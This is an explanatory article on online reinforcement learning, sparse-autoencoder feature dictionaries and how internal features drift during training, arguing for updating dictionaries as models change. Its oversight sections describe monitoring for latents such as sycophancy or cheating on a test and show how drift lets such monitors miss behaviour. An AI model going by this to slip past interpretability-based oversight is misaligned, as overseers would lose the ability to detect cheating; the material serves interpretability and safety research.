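# Online reinforcement learning, the drift of internal features, and the case for adaptive feature discovery

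## Online reinforcement learning, features and feature dictionaries

Online reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next round of answers, so the training data change as the model does. Developers use it to improve models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the result.

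Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside such a model. One of its main tools is the feature dictionary, a learned list of directions in the model's internal state, each of which ideally represents a concept a person could name. Researchers usually fit the dictionary once, to one version of the model. If training continues, the model changes but the dictionary doesn't, so it may misdescribe the model or miss new features. Changes in a model's features over training are called drift. The proposed remedy, adaptive feature discovery, is to update the dictionary during training so that it tracks changed features and adds new ones. The need for this depends on how much features drift, and findings on that differ between studies.

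### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where "policy" means the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI later used it for the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

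A step starts with a prompt, say a mathematics problem with a known solution. The software samples a group of answers to it from the current model; each answer is a rollout. A checker then scores them. Suppose there are four answers and the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the result 1, 0, 0, 1. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation:

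Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide by the number of answers, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, so the four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update therefore makes each token in the first and last answers more likely and each token in the middle two less likely, including any sound steps before the mistake.

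Advantages are relative to the group, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If only the first answer had been right, its advantage would have been about 1.73 and the others' about −0.58. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, even if all four were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. The model therefore learns only from prompts on which its scores vary, and the set of such prompts changes as it improves.

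Two further devices restrain the update. For each token, let ρ be the probability that the model now gives it, divided by the probability it had under the version of the model that wrote the answer. The training software maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Take ε = 0.2. For a token with advantage +1, the first term stops growing once ρ reaches 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from raising the probability further. For a token with advantage −1, the same happens once ρ has fallen to 0.8. Clipping matters because developers often reuse one batch of answers for several updates. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so the model had already gone through 15 updates when it came to learn from the last of them. The company set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1,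 a loose limit that lets a probability rise elevenfold. It found that a low limit cut off the learning signal for many tokens and that a high one could make training unstable.

The other device is an optional penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it here, one samples text from the current model and averages, over all tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of the current model's probability to a reference model's. The result is zero when the two models agree on every probability, and it grows as the current model favours tokens that are unlikely under the reference.

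The penalty's weight, β, was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The penalty may limit a model's total movement less than expected. When DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, it replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty tied the model to a recent version of itself rather than to its starting point. Some developers drop the penalty. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025), for example, omits it to allow more exploration.

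In supervised fine-tuning, the other common way to train a model further, developers collect example answers and train the model to assign a higher probability to each next token in them. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, distinguishes this method from reinforcement learning by the text that precedes each prediction. The current model has just written that text in reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning takes it from a dataset that stays the same as the model changes.

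*DeepSeekMath* isolates the effect of this choice by fine-tuning a small model on correct sampled answers, drawn from the starting model in one arm and from the current model in the other. The two arms did about equally well at first, but the online arm later pulled clearly ahead. The paper's explanation is that the current model's answers barely differ from the starting model's early in training but differ more as training continues.

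Online reinforcement learning can visibly change the text a model writes. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in them. Late in training, both the model and its text have changed, so a researcher who examines the model's internals cannot assume that differences from earlier measurements come from the model alone.

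### Activations, features and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for the token, called its activation. Researchers most often examine the vector called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It starts as an embedding, a vector that depends only on the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

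The individual numbers in this vector have no special status, because you could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The feature's strength is the activation's projection onto that direction, and an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. The architecture doesn't tie a concept to a particular direction, so training alone determines which direction represents it.

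In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require causal evidence as well as correlation before they call something a feature. Pushing the activation along the direction should change the model's behaviour in the matching way. They treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation. Linear readouts and interventions succeed with many concepts, but in some well-documented cases a model spreads a concept over several interacting subspaces or computes with it nonlinearly.

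A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, yet models seem to represent far more features than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can work, using a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

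Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. Along the two directions further away it registers as a negative number, which the network can filter out by setting negative values to zero. If features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, so the remaining interference does little harm. Large models can fit many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

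Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. It would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

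### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list from many activations. The usual instrument is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few dictionary entries and then tries to rebuild the activation from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

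z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is an activation with d numbers and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix E turns the activation into n scores, where n is much larger than d. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D multiplies each of its n columns by the matching score and adds them up to give the reconstruction x̂. Each of the n scores is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction in activation space. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the loss small over a large sample of activations. Instead of using TopK, older SAEs set negative scores to zero and add a penalty on the sum of the scores, which also shrinks the scores that should be large.

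The SAE learns without human labels. It finds whatever directions reconstruct activations well under the limit of k, and a latent may not match a feature that the model uses.

Three numbers describe the quality of the fit. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error one would make by always guessing the mean activation x̄:

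FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the dictionary does no better than predicting the mean. This value has to be reported together with L0, the number of active latents per token, because almost any dictionary reconstructs better if it can use more latents at once. With TopK, L0 equals k.

The last number is the share of dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as those that have not activated in 10 million tokens. A latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient from the loss, so it tends to stay inactive. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. To do this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the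 error left by the other latents.

A good score on these measures is weaker evidence than it looks. With enough latents, one for every activation that could occur, an SAE could reconstruct perfectly with k = 1 and reveal no structure. Small reconstruction errors can also have large effects. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with that same dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

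According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs fitted to the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. It is therefore risky to infer a difference between two models from a difference between their dictionaries.

### What dictionaries are for in oversight

To label a latent, which starts out as only a number, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. Anthropic used this method to find a latent for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI used it to find one in GPT-4 for the thought that humans have flaws. Labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still earned a high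 score.

Once the latents are labelled, an overseer can run the encoder over transcripts and flag those in which a worrying latent is active, without reading them all. However, a general latent sometimes fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", which has its own latent in the dictionary. A flag built on the general latent would miss such cases even on the model for which researchers fitted the dictionary.

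Researchers can also use latents to steer a model. While the model runs, they add a multiple α of a latent's direction d to the residual stream x, giving x′ = x + αd, and check whether the behaviour changes as expected from the latent's label. To test whether the behaviour depends on the latent, they subtract its contribution.

Finally, a dictionary can help to compare versions of a model. Researchers encode the activations of two checkpoints, or saved copies, and see which latents have become more or less active. They cannot fit a separate SAE to each checkpoint and compare entry by entry. Du, Tang and colleagues explain in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) that separately trained SAEs number their latents arbitrarily, so the same number in two dictionaries refers to unrelated directions. The simple solution is to use one dictionary for both checkpoints. *Persona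 Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did this with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. The researchers fitted the SAE to the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on documents of the kind used in pre-training, then applied it to chat conversations in versions that had received further training, so both the model and the type of text differed from those used to fit the SAE.

Each of these uses assumes that a latent keeps its meaning. A latent's label describes the passages that activated it when the label was written. If the latent now responds to other things, or if the model now represents the concept elsewhere, the latent flags the wrong transcripts, steering with it changes something other than the intended concept, and comparing checkpoints gives a wrong account of what training did.

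Refitting the dictionary for every checkpoint would avoid relying on old labels, but it takes a lot of text. Dictionaries are typically trained on hundreds of millions to billions of tokens: up to 500 million in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), 1 billion in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. At the high end, the GPT-4 dictionary used 40 billion and the GPT-4o dictionary 136 billion. A training step produces far less text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 512 answers per step. If an answer averages 5,000 tokens, a step yields about 2.6 million tokens, and a fit on 1 billion would need the output of some 390 steps, during which the model keeps changing. Updating a dictionary in step with training therefore requires either much more text from each checkpoint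 or a refitting method that needs far less.

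## How changes inside a model can defeat a dictionary fitted once

Updating a dictionary during training costs text and compute, so there has to be a reason to do it. The case for adaptive feature discovery has four premises:

- Online reinforcement learning changes a model's features.
- A fixed dictionary misses some of the changes that matter to an overseer.
- An updated dictionary can catch those changes with the text that training supplies.
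- No cheaper method does as well.

All four have to hold. For example, if features changed only in ways that the old dictionary still measured correctly, the dictionary would not need updating, however large the changes were.

No single work seems to defend all four premises for reinforcement learning. The closest is *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), which studies networks that learn one task after another. It suggests training SAEs alongside the model so that researchers can follow features in real time and protect knowledge that training would otherwise destroy, but leaves this to future work. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models repeatedly on their own unscored output and concluded that a dictionary that degrades as its model changes may only need adapting.

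*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) supports the claim that features change. Far more features entered or left the top 50 between consecutive checkpoints under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. The evidence on how well a fixed dictionary continues to work is mixed. In *SAE-FD* (2026), a frozen SAE for the language model Vicuna-7B lost only 4.36 percentage points of explained variance over eight successive tasks. But *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a dictionary effectively collapsed after ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its remedy is to penalise changes that the fixed dictionary cannot express, which is one alternative to updating the dictionary.

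The most encouraging evidence that limited data may be enough comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*. They refitted an SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B on 5 million activations from the chat version, and it was competitive with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Two training steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would yield roughly 5 million tokens, on the estimate given earlier.

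### Kinds of drift

Suppose a model has a feature for cheating on a test, and an overseer flags every transcript in which the matching latent is active. Whether the flag keeps working depends on how training changes the model.

| What changes | Effect on the old dictionary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Use:** the feature keeps its direction but becomes active more or less often, more or less strongly, or in other contexts | The latent tracks the change correctly, but its label may no longer fit | Write a new label |
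| **Direction:** the same concept moves to a different direction | The latent responds too weakly, and others may respond in its place | Refit the latent |
| **New feature:** the model starts to use a direction it did not use before | No latent matches, so the feature ends up in the reconstruction error or scattered over unrelated latents | Add a latent |
| **Lost feature:** the model stops using a direction | The latent falls silent or responds only to interference | Retire the latent |
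| **Data:** the text changes but the model does not | Other latents become active, and reconstruction may get worse | Fit the dictionary to the new text |

A shift in the data is easy to mistake for a change in the model. A dictionary fitted to web pages might do badly on the long answers that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote late in training, even if the weights had never changed. One can separate the two effects by running the same checkpoint on both kinds of text and then running both checkpoints on the same text. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat models in roughly this way and found that changing the text raised FVU more than changing the model did. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues), a preliminary note from Anthropic, refit one dictionary along two paths, one that introduces the new text before the new model and one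 that reverses the order.

Papers use "feature drift" for different kinds of change. Galichin and colleagues mean a change in how features are used, and they recommend monitoring existing features rather than only looking for new ones. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, mean a change in a feature's direction, which they found could continue after its meaning had settled. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), drift is the average change in a latent's value under a frozen SAE. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measures drift by the angles between the subspaces that activations occupy before and after training, which does not single out individual features. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different amounts of drift in the same model.

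### When a feature turns

The effect of a change of direction follows from simple geometry. Suppose a latent's direction d matches the cheating feature exactly, and the feature is active at strength s. The latent's value is then s. If training turns the feature by an angle t without weakening it, the latent's value falls to

s · cos t

and the latent leaves a remainder at right angles to d, with energy (squared length)

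s² · sin² t.

When a feature's direction has rotated 30 degrees away from the latent fitted to it, the latent registers 0.87 of the feature's true strength and leaves 25% of the feature's energy unexplained. At 60 degrees, it registers 0.50 of the strength and leaves 75% of the energy unexplained.

An alarm set at 80% of the feature's old strength no longer triggers once the feature has turned by more than about 37 degrees, since cos 37° is about 0.80, even though the model may represent cheating as strongly as ever. An instance twice as strong as usual would still trigger the alarm up to about 66 degrees, so the alarm misses weak instances first. In a TopK dictionary the loss can be more abrupt, because a weakened latent may drop out of the top k and be set to zero. Steering also becomes less effective. When the feature has turned by an angle t, adding αd to the activation pushes the feature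 by only α cos t, and the rest of the push goes in an unintended direction.

You can't tell from a latent's value alone whether a feature has changed direction or strength. The value halves if the feature turns by 60 degrees, but also if the feature keeps its direction and becomes half as strong. In principle you can distinguish the two cases by checking for a remainder, the part of the feature that the latent can't reconstruct, because only a turn leaves one. But a dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, and some of them may point close enough to the remainder to reconstruct it. Reconstruction then stays good, and the change of direction looks as if the model is using one concept less and several others more.

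Comparing whole activations reveals little about changes in individual features. If an activation is the sum of 32 equally strong features at right angles to one another, and one of them turns by 60 degrees into an unused direction, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still (31 + 0.5)/32, or 0.98. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind, in which activations before and after fine-tuning were nearly parallel but the latents of an SAE fitted to the base model diverged significantly.

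Bricken and colleagues point out that a model's entire representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works. Every latent would then be wrong and the overseer would need a new dictionary, but would learn nothing about the model's behaviour from the old one's failure. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* warns that refitting an SAE to an unchanged model also moves its directions, so a measured rotation may not come from the model.

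### What average reconstruction error hides

The obvious way to check an old dictionary is to compute its FVU on the new model. This works poorly for rare features. Let p be the share of tokens on which a feature is active, E its energy on those tokens, and V the average variance of an activation. If the dictionary misses the feature completely, FVU rises by

p · E / V.

If a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000 and its energy E on those tokens equals the variance V of an average activation, losing it completely raises FVU by 0.0001. That is a high estimate. If the feature is one of 32 equally strong ones on the token, E is V/32 and FVU rises by about 0.000003. If the feature has only rotated by an angle t, the dictionary still captures part of it, and the rise is also multiplied by sin² t.

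In the reinforcement learning run that Du and colleagues examined, FVU rose from 0.521 to 0.539. Losing 180 features of the more generous kind would produce the same increase. Meanwhile, about 28% of the latents active in either the base model or the final checkpoint were active in only one of them. Some of that turnover may be a harmless change in which features the model uses, but the small rise in FVU isn't enough to tell. An overseer who cares about rare behaviour has to measure the error on the tokens where that behaviour occurs.

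FVU can also stay low when common features change. Gupte and colleagues show why with a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE that keeps k perpendicular directions and projects each activation onto them. The best choice is the k directions along which activations vary most. Call the variances along all d such directions λ₁ to λ_d, from largest to smallest. The staleness penalty S is the old dictionary's error on the new model minus the error of the best refitted one, and it satisfies

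(λₖ − λₖ₊₁) · ‖sin Θ‖² ≤ S ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d) · ‖sin Θ‖²

where Θ stands for the angles between the old and new subspaces and ‖sin Θ‖² is the sum of their squared sines. If k is 1 and all the variance lies along one direction, this reduces to the sin² t of the single feature.

The penalty depends on how the subspace as a whole moves. If activations vary more by the same amount in every direction, the best subspace does not move and the penalty is zero. Rotation inside the subspace does not change the penalty either. If the directions of two latents turn by 45 degrees within the plane they share, the reconstruction stays the same, but a concept that one latent captured alone now appears in both, at 0.71 of its strength in each. A real SAE limits how many latents can be active, so many such rotations would increase its loss. The linear model therefore shows only that latents can be useless even when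 reconstruction is good.

The experiments show some sign of this. Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on about 5 million tokens written by the previous generation, and trained control models on the same amount of real text. Frozen SAEs deteriorated more on the self-trained models than on the controls, except at an early layer of Gemma. Refitting them closed most of the gap in reconstruction. In Pythia, though, classifiers limited to one to five latents still did worse than on the control, while classifiers using every latent did about as well, so the information was still there but had spread over more latents. Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind. The setting differs from reinforcement learning because nothing scored the text and the models got worse. Pythia's perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts, ended at 2.13 times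 the control's.

### Small steps and long runs

If a model changes only slightly from step to step, a dictionary should need only slight corrections. Xu and colleagues state this as a continuity theorem. It assumes that the gradient of the training loss never exceeds a length G. It also assumes that activations are Lipschitz continuous in the weights, meaning that an activation never moves more than L times as far as the weights do. For any small ε, if the learning rate η satisfies

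η < ε / (LG)

then one training step moves the activation of a given token in a given context by less than ε. The reasoning is short. Gradient descent moves the weights by η times the gradient, so by at most ηG, and the activation therefore moves by at most ηLG, which is less than ε.

This supports warm starts, because if activations have barely moved, the old dictionary is already close to a good one for the new model, and the fit can start from it. SAE-Track, the method that Xu and colleagues build on the theorem, refits each later SAE with less than a twentieth of the training steps needed for the first.

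The theorem gives no such guarantee for a dictionary that stays fixed for a whole run, because small movements can add up. Suppose each step moves an activation by at most 0.1% of its length. Over the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the bound allows a total movement of more than ten times that length. If every step moved the activation in the same direction, about 500 steps would turn it by 30 degrees. If the steps went in random directions, they would largely cancel, and the full run would move the activation by about 10% of its length. Both outcomes satisfy the theorem, so finding out which is closer to the truth requires measuring the movement.

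Its assumptions are also doubtful in practice, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may deviate from them. The proof uses plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a weight can move by about η even when its gradient is tiny. Gupte and colleagues, for instance, trained Pythia-160M using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00005, and clipped any gradient longer than 1 to that length. Under plain gradient descent, no step could then have moved the weights by more than 0.00005 in total. If AdamW moves each of 160 million weights by 0.00005, the total is 0.00005 × √160,000,000, or about 0.63, roughly 12,600 times as far. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because AdamW rescales the gradient afterwards. The constant L may also be very large,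 since a change in an early layer passes through every layer above it.

The theorem compares the same token in the same context before and after a step, but in online reinforcement learning the model writes new text at every step. The activations available for refitting can therefore change faster than the theorem's limit for any fixed text.

### Capacity and readouts

Masip and colleagues ask what makes features move and what is lost when they do. They represent each feature as a vector φᵢ, whose direction is the feature's direction and whose length is how strongly the layer encodes it. Training can rotate or scale this vector. A later part of the network recovers the feature by taking the dot product of the activation with a second vector, called a readout.

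How well any linear readout can work depends on the feature's allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features in the layer, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one of them then shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. A feature can thus lose capacity by turning towards another (overlap) or by becoming shorter while it overlaps with others (fading). A feature can also keep all its capacity and still be misread because it has moved and the readout has not, which Masip and colleagues call readout misalignment.

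A dictionary's encoder works like another set of readouts, except that training never updates it. The model's later layers can adjust as a feature's direction changes, so the model may still use the feature after the dictionary can no longer detect it. Refitting the dictionary fixes this, but it cannot restore capacity. If features have come to overlap or have faded, even an up-to-date dictionary will give noisier values than the original gave for the original model.

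To find out when features move, Masip and colleagues analyse a toy network whose output is a weighted sum of its features, ŷ = w · Σ fᵢφᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i. When the network learns a new task by gradient descent, the expected change in a feature's vector is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ · E[fᵢfⱼ] − βᵢ) w

Here E[fᵢfⱼ] measures how strongly features i and j are active together, γⱼ = w · φⱼ is how much the output relies on feature j, and βᵢ is the average of feature i's strength times the correct output. If the new task never activates feature i, both terms in the brackets are zero and the feature does not change. If the task activates feature i together with features that the output relies on, but feature i now counts towards the opposite answer, the bracketed expression is large and so is the change. Every change lies along the direction w, so a task can push many features at once.

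Simulations with five successive tasks were consistent with this. Forgetting was worst when the tasks activated the same features but used them differently, and it increased with more outputs or layers. In a small image classifier studied with a crosscoder (a dictionary fitted to several models at once), fading seemed to matter more than overlap, though this result is preliminary.

None of these experiments involves reinforcement learning, but the equation suggests which features it would change. A run on mathematics problems keeps activating the features that the model uses for reasoning and rewards some of their uses over others, so these features could change. They also appear constantly in the rollouts, which gives a refit plenty of examples. Features that never appear in the rollouts should be safer, but only in the toy network, where each feature has its own vector. A real model computes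 all its features with shared weights, and in the simulations with deeper networks, even tasks with no features in common caused some forgetting. A feature could therefore change direction during training without appearing in the rollouts, and a dictionary refitted only to the rollouts would have no examples of that feature to correct its entry.

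## How far online reinforcement learning moves a model, judged by outputs, weights and whole activations

Researchers can measure how far training has moved a model without using a dictionary, by comparing its token probabilities, weights or whole activations before and after training. By most of these measures, reinforcement learning moves a language model less than supervised fine-tuning does. This is only a weak reason to expect little feature drift, because all of a model's features can change direction while its outputs stay exactly the same.

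### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that among the many ways to solve a new task, online reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence. They start from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. The model gives the two right ones, A and B, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the two wrong ones 0.3 and 0.2. Now discard the wrong answers and rescale the rest, so that A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2. Of all the distributions that always give a right answer, this one is the closest to the current model. To see why, let p be the current distribution, p(right) its chance of success and p* the rescaled distribution. Any distribution q that gives only right answers satisfies

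KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p*) − log p(right)

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only if q equals p*. In the example, p* lies at a distance of −log 0.5, or 0.69. A supervised dataset in which every answer is B would be just as correct, but its target lies at a distance of −log 0.1, or 2.30.

With rewards of 1 and 0, a basic policy-gradient step in reinforcement learning raises the log-probability of the right answers in the model's own sample. This amounts to a supervised step towards the rescaled distribution p*. The updated model then supplies the p for the next step. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among the available policies that always succeed, this process converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

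The theorem needs strong conditions. The set of answers must be finite and the reward binary. The available policies must form an exponential family in which every answer keeps some probability, and at least one policy must always succeed. Taken literally, these last two conditions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the result is best read as describing a limit that training approaches. Each cycle must also fit its target exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, as the paper acknowledges, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee that a real run will follow it.

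Even the closest solution can be far from the starting model. The minimum distance is −log p(right), which is 0.69 for a model that succeeds half the time and 6.9 for one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Harder tasks can therefore produce larger changes.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their scores on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much more, most of all in mathematics.

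To find out what predicts this forgetting, the researchers used a small image classifier, which they could train about 500 times. They trained it to sort digits into odd and even, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models. This divergence is KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model, whereas the theorem concerns KL(π ‖ π₀). When the researchers trained the classifier on supervised labels built to minimise KL(π₀ ‖ π), it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

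A further experiment on the chemistry questions suggests that training on the model's own text keeps it close to the original. GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from the model's right answers both kept the model close. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, moved it further for the same accuracy.

The most important result for feature drift is that, in the classifier, the size of the change in activations explained only 52–55% of the variance in forgetting. The relation between the two also differed between training methods. A model's outputs and activations can therefore change by quite different amounts.

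### Where the pattern weakens

Part of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning may come from the learning rate. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separately varied the learning rate and the source of the training text in distillation, where a small model learns to match a larger one's token probabilities. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At 0.00005 it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and which model had written the text made little difference. Distillation isn't reinforcement learning, and Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for both methods, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain their whole result. But it could explain much of the difference between published models, whose developers chose their learning rates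 independently.

Two models whose outputs shift by similar amounts can also differ in how much of their earlier ability they keep. In a small study of Qwen3-0.6B, Nie found that the model's text shifted by 0.01093 after aggressive supervised fine-tuning and by 0.01098 after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model kept 83% of its score on two retention tests, while the reinforcement learning model kept 99%. Nie measured the shift roughly, from the words in the text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

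Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models by reinforcement learning on five recent tasks in succession, and the models did forget earlier tasks. Their explanation is that the usual KL penalty covers only text from the current task. What matters for an earlier task is the divergence on that task's own text, and the two agree only if the tasks are similar. They prove that the change in average reward on the earlier task is at most

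B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens and D the average divergence per token on the earlier task. If B is 1, H is 1,000 and D is only 0.0001, the bound still allows the success rate to fall by 22 percentage points. A developer who watches the KL divergence on mathematics problems may thus miss changes elsewhere, and the same goes for features that the mathematics problems don't activate.

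### Which weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. Even after its long training run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 86% of its original weights. The changed weights were in nearly every layer, and the update to a typical matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. An old feature dictionary is therefore not obviously safe to reuse at any layer.

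Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which has only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes about 60 updates in the same direction. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, performance stayed the same and the sparsity disappeared.

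Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the unchanged weights with a test designed for bfloat16. They found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, also changed many of the same weights, which rounding alone cannot explain. In one layer, the average overlap between two runs was 0.55–0.60, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected by chance.

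The changes also tended to avoid the parts of each matrix that matter most. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction, writes another and has a strength called a singular value. Reinforcement learning barely changed the strongest pieces. Supervised fine-tuning turned their directions considerably more. A standard bound explains why small updates have this effect:

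sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ

Here θ is the largest angle by which the space of the k strongest directions turns, ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the update, and γ is the gap between the kth singular value and the next. If the gap is 0.5 and the update has size 0.05, the space turns by at most about 6 degrees. Zhu and colleagues argue that each step of reinforcement learning changes the output probabilities only slightly, which keeps ΔW small. Their argument covers only a single step, so the evidence for whole runs comes from the measurements.

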